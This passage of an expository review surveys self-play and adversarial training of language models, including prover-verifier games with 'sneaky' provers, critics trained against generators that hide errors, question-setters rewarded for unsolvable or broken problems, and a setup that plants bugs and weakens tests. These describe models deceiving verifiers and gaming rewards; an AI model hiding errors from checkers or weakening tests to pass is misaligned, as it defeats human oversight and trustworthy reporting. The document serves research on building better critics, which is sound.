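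When Cohen and colleagues tested ChatGPT, it answered that an octahedron has eight vertices. An octahedron has six, because it is shaped like two square pyramids joined at the base, with four corners around the middle, one at the top and one at the bottom. The wrong answer may have come from the number of faces, which is eight.

SPIN can correct the mistake only if its dataset has a suitable prompt with "six" as the reference answer. The old model's "eight" then becomes the losing answer, and training lowers its probability relative to "six". But the old model writes only one answer per prompt in each round, so SPIN can miss the mistake by chance. If the model says "eight" 70 percent of the time, there is a 30 percent chance that it writes "six" in the first round and the mistake goes unnoticed. It would be worse if the dataset also gave "eight", because whenever the model wrote "six", SPIN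 would treat "eight" as the better answer and reinforce the mistake. This could happen with UltraChat, since OpenAI's models wrote its answers and an OpenAI model made this mistake.

AutoDetect can catch the mistake only if GPT-4 generates the question. If it does, GPT-4 writes a reference answer of six, gives "eight" a score of three or less, and then writes more questions about solid geometry. Suppose the target gives the number of faces whenever a question asks for vertices. It will answer that a cube has six vertices, when it has eight, and that an icosahedron has 20, when it has 12. It will get the tetrahedron right, because a tetrahedron has four of each. The agent that writes the questions receives only the scores, but the agent that reviews the failures might identify the pattern and add it as a new topic. Of the three methods, only AutoDetect is designed to get from a single mistake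 to the general weakness behind it.

AutoDetect would miss the mistake if none of its topics covered solids, which is possible because each category starts with at most six topics. It would also miss the mistake if GPT-4 scored answers as though an octahedron had eight vertices. GPT-4 would then accept the target's answer of "eight" and would mark the correct answer, "six", as wrong.

Cross-examination needs neither a dataset nor a reference answer. Once the examinee has said that there are 12 edges and 8 faces, its claim of eight vertices contradicts the formula $V-E+F=2$. The formula can't show which of the three numbers is wrong, but if the examiner assumes the other two are correct, it can calculate that there are six vertices.

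The method therefore works only if the examinee answers related questions correctly and the examiner can tell that those answers contradict the claim. ChatGPT had all three numbers and still accepted the claim. Even an examiner that used the formula could miss the mistake if the examinee had said 14 edges, because 8 − 14 + 8 = 2. A pyramid with a seven-sided base has exactly those numbers. To catch that, the examiner would also have to ask about the shape of the faces. Eight triangles have 24 sides in total, and each edge is shared by two triangles, so there can only be 12 edges.

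### Adversarial Taboo: a game with a winner and a loser

In some newer designs, either player can lose. In *Self-playing Adversarial Language Game Enhances LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Hu and colleagues (2024) had language models play Adversarial Taboo, a word game between an attacker and a defender. Only the attacker knows the target word, and it tries to get the defender to say the word without realising. The attacker may not say the word itself. The defender can announce one guess, at any time, and wins if it is right or loses if it is wrong. The game is a tie if neither player has won after a set number of turns, five in the main experiments.

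In one game, the target word was "momentum". The attacker started with a general question about physics, then asked what property keeps a ball moving in the same direction at constant speed. The defender answered that it was the ball's momentum, and lost. In another game, the attacker revealed too much by describing a black and white animal from China that loves bamboo, and the defender guessed "panda".

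A program determines the winner by searching the conversation for the target word, its plural and its forms with endings such as "-ed" and "-ing". This takes less compute than a judge model and is harder to fool, but the list of forms is incomplete. When the word was "vaccine", one defender said "vaccination" without losing, then guessed the word and won.

The attacker's total reward is +1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a tie, and the defender's is always the opposite. Their instructions are opposed too. Later moves get a larger share of the reward, with each move's share 0.8 times that of the one after it.

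The two roles are less opposed in training than in scoring. The open models of the time couldn't reliably follow the rules, so Cheng, Hu and colleagues first trained LLaMA-2-7B and Baichuan-2-13B to imitate games that GPT-4 had played against itself. Each model then played one game against a copy of itself for each of about 50,000 common words. From these games, the researchers used only the winners' moves for training, because penalising the losers' moves made training unstable and damaged the models' general language ability. The same model learned from both sides' wins, along with some ordinary fine-tuning examples. The researchers ran three rounds of self-play and training.

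LLaMA-2-7B's average over eight benchmarks, mostly of reasoning, rose from 49.17 to 52.58, and Baichuan-2-13B's rose from 54.21 to 56.75. Only part of this gain came from the games between copies. Imitating GPT-4's games had already raised the averages to 50.22 and 55.45, and continuing with ordinary fine-tuning instead of self-play raised them to 51.20 and 55.80. The first round of self-play beat this control by 0.49 and 0.29 points, and the third by 1.38 and 0.95. Baichuan's score on MMLU, which tests subject knowledge, fell from 59.00 to 57.75.

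To test whether the opposing roles matter, Cheng, Hu and colleagues also trained LLaMA-2-7B on two cooperative games, Twenty Questions and a city-guessing game. After one round of self-play, these models averaged 47.79 and 48.78, below the untrained model, while the Taboo model averaged 51.69. But the cooperative models learned from 10,000 games instead of about 50,000, and the city game covers a much narrower range of subjects. Either difference could explain some of the gap.

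The models also got better at the game. They won more often against GPT-4 after each round, and their games became shorter. Cheng, Hu and colleagues say they don't know whether the models picked up habits such as bluffing.

Winning at Taboo depends little on whether a player's answers are true. If the target word were "eight", an attacker could ask how many faces an octahedron has, and a defender who answered correctly would lose. The game can train a model to draw inferences from hints and choose its words carefully, but it can't expose false beliefs such as the one about vertices.

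### MathDuels: every model sets problems and solves them

In *MathDuels*, Xu, Jin and colleagues (2026) built a contest in which correctness does decide the result. They took the idea from a 1535 duel in which the Venetian mathematician Niccolò Tartaglia and his challenger Antonio Maria Fior set each other thirty problems. Tartaglia solved all thirty, and Fior solved none.

Nineteen contestants took part, although some were the same model with a high or low setting for how long it reasons. The contest has four stages.

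1. Each contestant writes 30 problems across six areas of mathematics. For each one, it first writes its own instructions for making a hard problem, then follows them, then revises the problem to make it harder. It also supplies an answer, which must be a single mathematical expression.
2. Every other contestant tries to solve the problem, and a program compares the answers with the author's.
3. If any solver disagrees with the author, GPT-5.4 acts as verifier. It throws out a problem that has no single well-defined answer. Otherwise, it picks the correct answer from those on offer, which may overrule the author.
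4. A statistical model turns the results into ratings.

The statistical model is the Rasch model, which comes from educational testing. *TopicResponse* (2016), for example, used it to measure students' ability in online courses. It gives each solver an ability $s$ and each problem a difficulty $d$, and assumes that the chance of a correct answer is

$$P(\text{correct})=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(s-d)}}.$$

A solver whose ability equals a problem's difficulty has a 50 percent chance of solving it, and a solver one unit above has a 73 percent chance. Xu and colleagues estimate all the abilities and difficulties together by choosing the values that make the actual results most probable. Each result pulls on the estimates in proportion to how surprising it was. If a solver with a 90 percent chance succeeds, the result pulls its ability up with a strength of 0.1 and the problem's difficulty down with the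 same strength. If it fails, the strength is 0.9 and the directions are reversed. The estimated difficulty of a problem that everyone solved would otherwise fall without limit, so the calculation includes a small penalty on extreme difficulties.

A contestant's rating as an author is the average difficulty of its problems, and its overall rating is the average of its author and solver ratings. A correct answer therefore raises the solver's rating and lowers the author's, so both contestants' ratings are at stake. However, the ratings aren't used for training, and no parameters change.

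Xu and colleagues had to stop authors from gaining by writing bad problems. A problem that the verifier throws out isn't counted. If a problem is sound but its author answered it wrong, the author's credit for difficulty is capped at the average for the problems it answered correctly. Authors aren't penalized for broken problems, which could encourage carelessness, but the verifier threw out only 11 of the 570.

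The two ratings often disagreed. The table gives some of the clearest cases, with each contestant's rank in brackets.

| Contestant | Solving | Writing problems | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, high | 2214 (2) | 1624 (1) | 1919 (1) |
| GPT-5.4, high | 2268 (1) | 1473 (2) | 1870 (2) |
| Qwen 3.5 | 1972 (5) | 1123 (13) | 1548 (9) |
| Grok 4.20, high | 1950 (7) | 1020 (19) | 1485 (12) |
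| Gemini 3 Flash, low | 1264 (19) | 1226 (8) | 1245 (19) |

A lead of 400 points multiplies the odds of solving a problem by ten. Across all 19 contestants, the ranks for solving and writing correlate at about 0.6, so good solvers tend to be good authors, but there are large exceptions. The order at the top is uncertain because the ranges of plausible overall ratings for Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 overlap.

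Writing a problem that the others couldn't solve was hard. About 39 percent of the valid problems didn't separate the solvers, because every solver got them right. The more difficult problems often looked simple. GPT-5.2 wrote an advanced topology problem that about 90 percent of solvers got right, because the method was clear to anyone who knew the subject. It also wrote a short puzzle about colouring the corners of a 12-sided polygon, which only about 60 percent solved because it gave no hint of how to begin.

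Some authors couldn't solve their own problems. Kimi K2.5 asked how many subsets of the numbers from 1 to 12 have no two members that differ by 1, 2, 10 or 11. This is the same as choosing numbers on a clock face that are at least three places apart. Kimi answered 199, but most of the solvers found the correct answer, 98. Like AuditDM's auditor, an author can write a revealing question without knowing the answer, as long as something else determines the correct one.

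Xu and colleagues argue that the contest won't go out of date as a fixed benchmark does, because stronger models will write harder problems. As evidence, they report that 27.6 percent of the problems written by the two newest contestants, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4, were too hard for at least one of the three best older solvers, compared with 8.0 percent of the other contestants' problems. It is plausible that the newer models write harder problems, but the paper counts 275 problems by these two contestants, and at 30 each there should be only 60. The 275 probably include problems from outside the main contest.

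The verifier is a more serious concern, because GPT-5.4 was also the top-rated solver and could end up judging its own answers. Xu and colleagues repeated the check on 414 problems with Gemini 3.1 Pro as verifier. The two verifiers agreed on whether to keep 97.5 percent of the problems, and on the right answer to 99.4 percent of those both kept. This makes it unlikely that GPT-5.4 simply favoured its own answers, although Gemini was also one of the solvers.

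The verifier also acts only when somebody disagrees. Suppose a contestant asked how many vertices an octahedron has and wrongly gave eight as the answer. If one solver said six, the verifier would presumably correct the problem. If every solver said eight, the verifier would not check it, and the contest would record an easy problem that everyone had solved.

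## What happens when a critic is trained against a model that hides errors?

SPIN's critic is only a ratio of two probabilities, and cross-examination doesn't reward the examinee for hiding a mistake. Several newer methods train a critic that writes out its objections, and some train it against a generator that is rewarded for errors the critic misses.

### Why researchers plant errors

To train a critic, researchers need to know whether its objections are right. If the answers come straight from a model, someone has to find the errors first, which is the task the critic is supposed to learn. Researchers can avoid this by having a person or a program insert an error at a known place in a correct solution. They then know the right verdict in advance, and no one has to label the critic's output.

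For *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024), human contractors added subtle bugs to code that ChatGPT had written, described each bug as if they had found it in a review, and checked that a critic model missed it at least once in three tries. They then ranked several critiques of the altered code, and McAleese and colleagues used the rankings to train CriticGPT, a critic based on GPT-4. When the code had no known bug, raters struggled to check obscure objections and to notice what a critique had left out, and they agreed with one another less. Critics trained only on unmodified code did much worse in automated tests. McAleese and colleagues suggested that a model might eventually add the bugs instead.

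### Prover-verifier games

Another OpenAI project, published the same month, did train a model to produce deceptive errors. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) mainly wanted solutions that people could check. When they trained a model only for correct answers to school word problems, its solutions became hard for people to judge in the 45 seconds they had.

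Their game has a large generator, called the prover, and a much smaller critic, called the verifier. A prompt tells the prover to be either helpful or sneaky. In each round, the verifier first learns to score correct solutions above incorrect ones, using the known answers to the problems as labels. The prover then trains by reinforcement learning. Let $V'$ be the verifier's score for a solution minus the average score for the same problem and role. If $V'$ is positive, the reward is

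$$R=\begin{cases}+V' & \text{helpful and right, or sneaky and wrong}\\ -V' & \text{helpful and wrong, or sneaky and right.}\end{cases}$$

Any other solution gets −1. The sneaky prover therefore has to be both wrong and convincing. The next verifier trains partly on its solutions.

To test the verifiers, Kirchner and colleagues trained separate sneaky provers against them. The provers generally needed more training to fool verifiers from later rounds. When the verifier had a hundredth of the prover's pretraining compute, none of the attacks succeeded after the initial round. A verifier as large as the prover did not become more robust, perhaps because a similar model can more easily predict the verifier's mistakes.

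As training went on, people also got better at judging the helpful prover's solutions and worse at judging the sneaky prover's, although the second result comes from a pilot study that the researchers describe as potentially flawed. The helpful prover solved fewer problems than the model trained only for correctness, a loss that Kirchner and colleagues call a legibility tax. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (2026) splits the helpful role between one model that solves the problem and another that translates the solution into a checkable form, and reports no such tax.

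One of the 2024 tests used errors closer to natural ones. Each verifier picked from a set of solutions, half correct and half incorrect, written by that round's helpful prover, which had been rewarded for correct solutions. Later verifiers picked a correct solution more often, but the prover had also changed between rounds, so its errors may simply have become easier to recognise.

### Self-Play Critic: spoiling one step

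The prover-verifier game evaluates whole solutions by their final answers, which doesn't show where a solution went wrong. *SPC* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), short for Self-Play Critic, moves the contest to single steps. It starts with two copies of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and trains one as a "sneaky generator" and the other as a critic.

1. Solver models with 7 to 32 billion parameters write step-by-step solutions to mathematics problems, and a program picks a random step from a correct solution.
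2. The sneaky generator chooses one of five types of error and rewrites the step to contain it.
3. The solver finishes the solution several times from the original step and several times from the altered one. The altered step counts as an error only if the original leads to the right answer at least 75 percent of the time and the altered step never does.
4. The critic receives the problem, the earlier steps and the altered step, and writes a short critique that ends with a verdict.
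5. If the critic rejects the step, it gets +1 and the generator −1. If the critic accepts it, the rewards are reversed. The generator also gets −1 when its step fails the check.

One example task is to convert the binary number 1011001 to base 4. The correct step joins the digits into 1121. The sneaky generator wrote 11121 instead, the critic identified the extra digit, and the generator lost. The critic also has to judge unaltered steps, so it can't win by rejecting everything.

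The check in step 3 tests a step's consequences instead of the step itself. It is unlikely to count a harmless change as an error by chance. If the solver still had a 75 percent chance of success after the altered step, all four attempts would fail only 0.4 percent of the time. But the check misses a false step that the solver notices and repairs, and it could count a true step as an error if that step leads the solver into a dead end.

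The game needs no human labels, but both models first learned from PRM800K, a collection of solutions in which people had marked each step as right or wrong. GPT-4 wrote the example alterations for the generator and shortened another model's critiques for the critic. The human labels were then used to filter out critiques with the wrong verdict.

Chen, Zhang and colleagues tested the critic on human-labelled steps from models that were not trying to deceive it. ProcessBench and PRM800K contain ordinary solutions, while DeltaBench contains the much longer chains of thought of reasoning models. The table shows the percentage of steps the critic judged correctly. Half of the test steps were wrong, so guessing would score 50%.

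| Critic | ProcessBench | PRM800K | PRM800K, right steps | PRM800K, wrong steps | DeltaBench | DeltaBench, right steps | DeltaBench, wrong steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, untrained | 62.8 | 52.8 | 24.1 | 81.6 | 48.2 | 21.8 | 74.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 75.2 | 71.4 | 67.3 | 75.5 | 50.9 | 54.9 | 46.9 |
| SPC before self-play | 70.8 | 71.0 | 67.8 | 74.2 | 54.9 | 45.9 | 64.0 |
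| SPC, round 1 | 76.8 | 72.8 | 59.4 | 86.1 | 58.8 | 68.4 | 49.3 |
| SPC, round 2 | 77.7 | 75.8 | 74.8 | 76.9 | 60.5 | 68.2 | 52.8 |

Self-play raised the average on all three benchmarks, and the final critic beat every other model tested, including GPT-4o. On ProcessBench, the preparation before self-play added 8.0 points, and self-play added another 6.9. Although the method was designed to expose hidden errors, it mostly reduced false alarms, which the averages don't show. Over the two rounds on DeltaBench, the critic became much better at accepting correct steps, but the share of wrong steps it caught fell from 64.0 to 52.8 percent. On PRM800K, it gained 7.0 points on correct steps and 2.7 on wrong ones.

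Most of the ProcessBench gain also came before the generator had learned to deceive. The first round produced 6.0 of the 6.9 points, using errors planted by the initial generator, which had only been trained to imitate examples. The second round, the only one to use a generator trained against the critic, produced 3.0 of the 4.8 points gained on PRM800K and 1.7 of the 5.6 on DeltaBench. That round also added new data, so its gains may not come from better deception.

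The ablations show that the generator and critic need to be fairly evenly matched. After one round, the new generator fooled the new critic with only 13.2 percent of its valid errors, and training on games between these two lowered the critic's ProcessBench score from 76.8 to 72.0. The researchers then matched the new generator with the original critic, which it fooled 32.5 percent of the time. They retrained the original critic on the data from both rounds, which gave the final score of 77.7. Training also worked better when it paired right and wrong verdicts on the same step. The score after the first round was 76.8 with these pairs and 75.0 without them.

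Another ablation removed the sneaky generator's penalty for altered steps that didn't make the solver fail. Without the penalty, the share of alterations that made the solver fail fell from 21.5 percent before self-play to 12.1 percent. With it, the share rose to 33.6 percent over two rounds, so even the best generator failed to plant a real error about two times in three.

Chen, Zhang and colleagues also used the critic to guide solvers. The solver writes one step at a time and rewrites any step the critic rejects, up to five times. On MATH500, a set of competition problems, this raised the accuracy of Llama-3.1-8B from 47.0 to 54.5 percent, Qwen2.5-32B from 78.0 to 83.0 and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B from 87.7 to 92.3. Voting over five answers without the critic did about as well, at 55.6, 82.0 and 92.2. Voting over five guided solutions did better than either method, at 62.8, 85.2 and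 94.0. On AIME 2024, a harder competition, Qwen2.5-32B solved 23.3 percent with guidance and voting and 16.7 percent with voting alone, a difference of only two problems out of 30.

The critic raises many false alarms, so it would be more useful for guiding a solver, where a false alarm only leads to an unnecessary rewrite, than for reporting errors to a person. At the critic's DeltaBench rates, if ten of a hundred steps were wrong, it would catch about 5 of them and wrongly flag about 29 correct steps.

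### The Hide and Seek Game

*Hide and Seek with LLMs* (Zou, Wei and colleagues, 2026) rewards the critic both for reaching the right verdict and for raising objections that help to repair the answer. One model, Qwen3-4B, plays both roles under different prompts. As Sneaky, it writes a whole solution with a hidden error. As Diagnosis, it receives that solution and the reference answer, and writes a report on what is wrong. A separate model, which isn't trained, then uses the report to try to correct the solution.

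The rewards combine a main goal $a$ with a secondary goal $b$:

$$R(a,b)=\max(a,\,0.05)\,(0.6+0.4\,b).$$

The main goal for Diagnosis is the right verdict, and the secondary goal is a successful correction. Sneaky's main goal is a wrong answer, and its secondary goal is for Diagnosis and the correction to fail. If both players keep to the required format and length, the formula gives these rewards for a wrong answer:

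| What happens | Diagnosis | Sneaky |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis notices the error and the correction works | 1.00 | 0.61 |
| Diagnosis notices the error but the correction fails | 0.60 | 0.76 |
| Diagnosis misses the error and the correction fails | 0.03 | 0.99 |

The rewards are less opposed than in SPC, since Sneaky earns more than half of the maximum just for being wrong. Training ran for 600 steps on problems from GSM8K, the MATH competition set and NuminaMath-TIR. At each step, Sneaky wrote eight solutions, and Diagnosis trained on the one that earned Sneaky the highest reward.

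For the main test, the trained Sneaky wrote wrong solutions to new problems from the same three sources. Five models that had not been trained in the game tried to correct each solution, once using their own report on it and once using a report from the trained Diagnosis. The trained reports raised the average success rate by 16.8 points for DeepSeek-V3, from 53.2 to 70.0 percent, and by 31.4 points for GPT-4o, from 35.6 to 67.0 percent. The claim of 16.8 to 31.4 percent higher accuracy comes from these figures, which measure how often the correction succeeded, not how often the diagnosis was right.

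The comparison may have been uneven, because Diagnosis always had the reference answer and Zou and colleagues don't say whether the five models had it when they wrote their own reports. If they did not, part of Diagnosis's margin could come from its reports revealing the answer. The correcting model did not see the original question in training. If it did not see the question in the test either, that would help explain why GPT-4o, using its own reports, repaired only 36 percent of the school word problems.

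GPT-4o also compared the reports directly on 94 NuminaMath-TIR problems. It rated the trained report better than its own on 30 problems, worse on 5 and tied on 59. For each of the other four models, between 66 and 73 of the 94 comparisons were ties. The trained reports were better on this measure too, but by a much smaller margin than in correction rates.

The game did produce better-hidden errors. The five models failed to correct 56 percent of Sneaky's solutions, compared with 39 percent when Sneaky trained against a fixed scoring model and 27 percent when it trained without an opponent. With no opponent, about a third of the solutions gave a different final answer from the one their reasoning supported. Against the scoring model, almost 95 percent contained an obvious clue, such as an explicit mention of the mistake. The scoring model apparently gave such solutions high scores, so training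 against it didn't push Sneaky to hide its errors the way training against a critic that had to find them did.

Sneaky produced all the errors in these tests, so the tests show that Diagnosis can find errors made by the model it trained against. Zou and colleagues did not test Diagnosis on natural errors.

### DeepSeekMath-V2: rewarding a model for admitting errors

In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) trained a generator and a critic together without planting errors. They wanted a model that writes mathematical proofs in ordinary language. A proof often has no final answer to check, and a correct final answer can follow from faulty reasoning. They collected 17,503 competition problems, had an earlier DeepSeek model write proofs, and asked mathematicians to score a sample of the proofs, giving 1 for a complete proof, 0.5 for one with minor errors and 0 for one with a fatal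 flaw.

The critic, called the verifier, lists the problems it finds in a proof and gives a score. At first its reward depended on the format of its response and on how close the score was to the expert's, so it could be rewarded for giving a flawed proof the right score for an invented reason. Planting errors would avoid this, because the location of the fault would be known. Shao and colleagues instead trained a *meta-verifier*, using experts' ratings of the verifier's critiques, to check whether the reported problems exist and justify the score. They then multiplied the verifier's reward by the meta-verifier's rating. The average rating of the verifier's critiques rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while its scores stayed equally accurate. The improvement may look larger than it was, because the meta-verifier's ratings were used both to reward the verifier and to measure its progress.

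The generator writes a proof and then reviews it. Apart from a format requirement, its reward is

$$R=0.76\,s+0.24\,(1-|s'-s|)\,m,$$

where $s$ is the verifier's score for the proof, $s'$ is the score the generator gives itself, and $m$ is the meta-verifier's rating of the generator's review. A fatally flawed proof that the generator presents as perfect earns 0. The same proof with an accurate account of its flaws earns 0.24, and a complete proof with an accurate review earns 1. A sneaky generator loses reward when the critic finds its error, while this one gains reward by pointing the error out.

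As the generator improved, its errors became harder for experts to find. Shao and colleagues therefore had the verifier examine each proof many times and the meta-verifier check every reported problem. If enough of the critiques that gave the lowest score held up, the proof got that score, and if no reported problem held up, it got a 1. In the last two rounds, these automatic labels replaced human labelling entirely. Repetition helps with errors that the verifier sometimes notices. If one reading has a 20 percent chance of finding an error, sixteen independent readings have a 97 percent chance. But a proof whose only error is one the verifier never notices would get a 1, and the next verifier would learn to accept that error. Shao and colleagues report that the automatic labels agreed well with experts' judgements.

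The final model solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, an undergraduate competition where the best human score was 90. Mathematicians graded the proofs. For each problem, the model began with 64 proofs and 64 critiques of each, then revised the best proofs for up to 16 rounds. The results show that the whole system works on errors the generator makes naturally, but they don't show how much the meta-verifier, the self-review or the amount of computation contributed. Before the generator trained on self-review, it tended to call its own proofs correct even when the verifier easily found flaws in them.

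### Do planted errors resemble natural ones?

A critic could become very good at finding planted errors without getting better at finding natural ones. In *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models*, Wu, Kapur and colleagues (2025) found a large gap between the two. They trained three models with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters on multiplication and small Sudoku puzzles. In a fifth of the training solutions, a program inserted wrong steps, each followed by an admission of the mistake and the correct step. They then cut off new solutions just after an error and checked whether the model recognised it.

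On multiplication, Gemma-3 recognised 83 percent of planted errors but only 20 percent of natural ones, which came from a copy of the model trained on clean solutions. Unfamiliar types of error can't explain this gap, because the program that planted the errors could reproduce 99 percent of Gemma's natural errors exactly. On Sudoku, Qwen2.5 recognised 94 percent of planted errors and 8 percent of natural ones, though the researchers measured the overlap between the two kinds only for multiplication. Wu and colleagues conclude that natural errors depend on their context. A model makes them where it gives the wrong step a high probability, so a random error is probably easier to notice because the model would be unlikely to write it.

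These were small models learning to correct themselves by imitation, so the finding may not carry over to a separate critic trained by reinforcement learning. But SPC's check creates a similar mismatch. It accepts only errors planted at points from which the solver would usually have succeeded, while natural errors presumably cluster where the solver struggles. This may be one reason SPC's critic improved so little at catching natural errors.

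In *Pigeonholing* (2026), reinforcement learning with synthetic errors did help, including on datasets not used in training. When its own earlier errors were in the conversation, a model trained this way was 43 percent more accurate, in relative terms, than one trained with ordinary reinforcement learning. The test measured whether the model could solve the problem despite the errors, which it might do without identifying them.

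CriticGPT provides the best evidence that training on planted errors can help with natural ones. Most of its training data contained planted bugs, yet it found more bugs and raised fewer false objections than a ChatGPT model with comparable training when both were tested on bugs that ChatGPT had produced itself. But its advantage over people may be smaller on natural errors. Raters preferred model critiques to human ones more than 80 percent of the time on planted bugs and 63 percent of the time on natural ones.

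McAleese and colleagues also ran CriticGPT on ChatGPT training answers, mostly not about code, that a first reviewer had called flawless. When CriticGPT reported a problem, a second reviewer agreed 24 percent of the time that the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. Reviewers without a critique gave similarly low ratings to only 6 percent of "flawless" answers. The two groups aren't directly comparable, because CriticGPT selected the answers in the first group, but the first reviewers had clearly missed some of these naturally occurring errors.

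The tests on natural bugs in code were probably too easy, because they included only bugs that a person had already caught. The planted bugs were more severe on average and harder for people to find.

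## What happens when a question-setter is trained against a solver?

Sneaky generators hide errors in answers, but in a related family of games, one player, the question-setter, writes problems for the other, the solver. The setter earns reward for problems that are valid and hard for the current solver, and the solver earns reward for solving them. Training updates both players, whereas AutoDetect's Questioner adapted to its target only through its prompt. The hope is that the setter will keep producing problems of the right difficulty as the solver improves, without people having to write them.

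### Why failures alone are a bad reward

Suppose the setter supplies an answer with each problem and earns $1-s$, where the solve rate $s$ is the share of the solver's attempts that match this answer. The setter earns the full reward when no attempt matches, which can happen because the problem is very hard, but also because it is missing a number or has the wrong answer attached. If the setter asks how many vertices an octahedron has and gives eight as the answer, a solver that correctly says six is marked wrong every time. Broken problems are much easier to write than hard ones, so training pushes the setter towards them.

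Like AuditDM's auditor, the solver learns nothing when all its attempts earn the same reward. If one attempt happens to be "eight", the result is worse, because training then reinforces the mistake. The setter therefore needs a check that its problems are valid, a reward that depends on more than the solver's failure, or both.

### Four rules for rewarding the setter

In *SAGE*, the setter predicts the solution to its own problem and earns a positive reward only if its answer is correct and the opponent's is wrong. Running the code determines which answers to programming problems are correct, and an outside language model grades answers to mathematics problems.

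*Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025) uses one model to both set and solve puzzles about short Python programs. The setter's reward is $1-s$, where $s$ is the solver's success rate, but it gets no reward when the solver always succeeds or always fails. The system runs each program to get the right output, so the setter can't supply a wrong one.

Huang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *R-Zero*, start two models from the same base and train them in turn, without a program to check the answers. The solver attempts each question several times, and its most common answer becomes the label. If $m$ is the share of attempts that give this answer, the setter's reward is

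$$1-2\left|m-\tfrac12\right|,$$

minus a penalty for questions that resemble others in the same batch. The reward is highest when half the attempts agree.

*Better LLM Reasoning via Dual-Play* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) describes PasoDoble, which also trains two separate models. The setter reads a passage from a collection of mathematical texts and writes a question with an answer. Its reward is $1.1-s$, where $s$ is the solve rate, plus up to 0.2 if the question differs from its recent ones. The reward is zero if $s$ is 0.2 or less or the question is too repetitive.

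The table shows the reward each rule gives when the solver tries a problem eight times, assuming that the setter's own answer is right and that no two wrong attempts give the same answer. It counts each win under SAGE as 1 and omits the terms for variety.

| Correct attempts out of eight | SAGE | Absolute Zero | R-Zero | PasoDoble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.25 | 0 |
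| 2 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.85 |
| 4 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.60 |
| 6 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.35 |
| 8 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.10 |

The reward rules differ most on the hardest problems. SAGE gives the highest reward for a problem that the solver never solves, which is safe only if the check on the setter's answer is reliable. PasoDoble has no such check, so it treats a solve rate at or below a low cutoff as a sign that the setter's answer is wrong. Zhang and colleagues tested this assumption by having GPT-5 mini answer samples of the setter's questions. The setter's answer matched GPT-5 mini's for 31 percent of questions at or below the cutoff, 73 percent of those the solver sometimes got right, and 90 percent of those it always got right. The cutoff removes mostly bad questions, but it also removes some good hard ones. About a quarter of the questions that remain for training still seem to have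 wrong answers.

R-Zero can reward the question-setter for a problem that nobody has solved. If four of the solver's eight attempts give the same wrong answer, the setter gets the maximum reward and the solver trains on that answer as if it were correct.

The number of attempts also affects which problems pay best. Under Absolute Zero's rule, a problem that the solver has probability $p$ of solving earns on average

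$$(1-p)-(1-p)^8$$

over eight attempts. The rule seems to favour problems that are only just solvable, but if the solver succeeds one time in ten, all eight attempts fail 43 percent of the time and the setter gets nothing. The average reward peaks at a solve rate of about 26 percent.

The exact target may not matter much. In *Towards Understanding Self-play for LLM Reasoning*, Chae, Alam and Rastogi (2025) gave Absolute Zero a reward that peaked at a solve rate of one half, much as R-Zero's peaks when half of the solver's answers agree. Final validation accuracy fell by 2 percent. *Self-Evolving Visual Agent via Margin Reward* (2026) raises a different objection for models that learn to use tools. R-Zero's reward measures how confused the solver is, but a tool wouldn't necessarily help to solve a confusing problem.

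### How much did the solvers gain?

Each Absolute Zero puzzle has a program, an input and an output, and the solver has to work out one of them. For example, a program might reverse a word and delete its vowels, so that "table" becomes "lbt". The solver might have to predict "lbt", find an input that produces it, or write the program from examples. This training raised the average scores of Qwen coding models with 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters by 5.7, 10.2 and 13.2 points. The 7-billion-parameter model gained 15.2 points in mathematics, although it had practised only on programs.

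Chae and colleagues tested whether such gains reflect new abilities. They gave models many attempts at each problem and counted the problem as solved if any attempt was right. Models trained with Absolute Zero did better than the untrained models when given few attempts. The untrained models did better when given many, but that difference wasn't statistically significant. Reinforcement learning can only reward answers that the model already produces occasionally, so the game may mostly make those answers more frequent.

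Independent comparisons of the methods don't entirely agree. In *R-Diverse* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026), Qwen3-4B-Base's average on seven mathematics benchmarks rose from 42.6 to 46.4 with Absolute Zero and to 49.1 with R-Zero. Qwen3-8B-Base's average rose from 49.2 to 52.7 with Absolute Zero and to 54.7 with R-Zero. But *SAGE* (2026), which describes a four-agent system, reports that Absolute Zero significantly lowered Qwen3-4B-Base's mathematics average.

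SAGE, the method with a setter and an opponent, trained Qwen and Llama models with 1 to 4 billion parameters. Its best gains were 10 percent on MATH, 8 percent on the Python problems of MBPP and 6 percent on ARC-Challenge, a science test. Training on code also helped with mathematics, and vice versa. Removing the opponent, while still verifying rewards by running the code, made the improvement 40 to 70 percent smaller. This is fairly direct evidence that an opponent adds to the benefit of verified practice.

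PasoDoble's results vary more with model size. On six mathematics benchmarks, Qwen3-4B's average rose from 35.3 to 51.2, while Qwen2.5-0.5B's rose only from 11.7 to 12.1. Part of Qwen3-4B's gain came from a short round of supervised fine-tuning before the game, which raised its average to 41.5. When Zhang and colleagues had a single Qwen3-1.7B model play both roles, it averaged 35.1, compared with 38.3 for two models.

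An ablation on the same 1.7-billion-parameter model makes these gains hard to interpret. Zhang and colleagues rewarded answers by coin toss instead of by correctness, but still gave nothing for answers in the wrong format. The solver's average still rose from 24.6 before the game to 32.2. More than half of its gain in the full game could therefore have come without any information about which answers were right. When they removed the format condition too, the average fell to 0.75.

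### Planting bugs and repairing them

In *Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL*, Wei, Sun and colleagues (2025) apply setter-solver training to real software projects. A single model plants bugs as the setter and repairs them as the solver.

1. The setter explores a project and works out how to run its tests. It then changes the code to introduce a bug and weakens the tests so that they no longer catch it.
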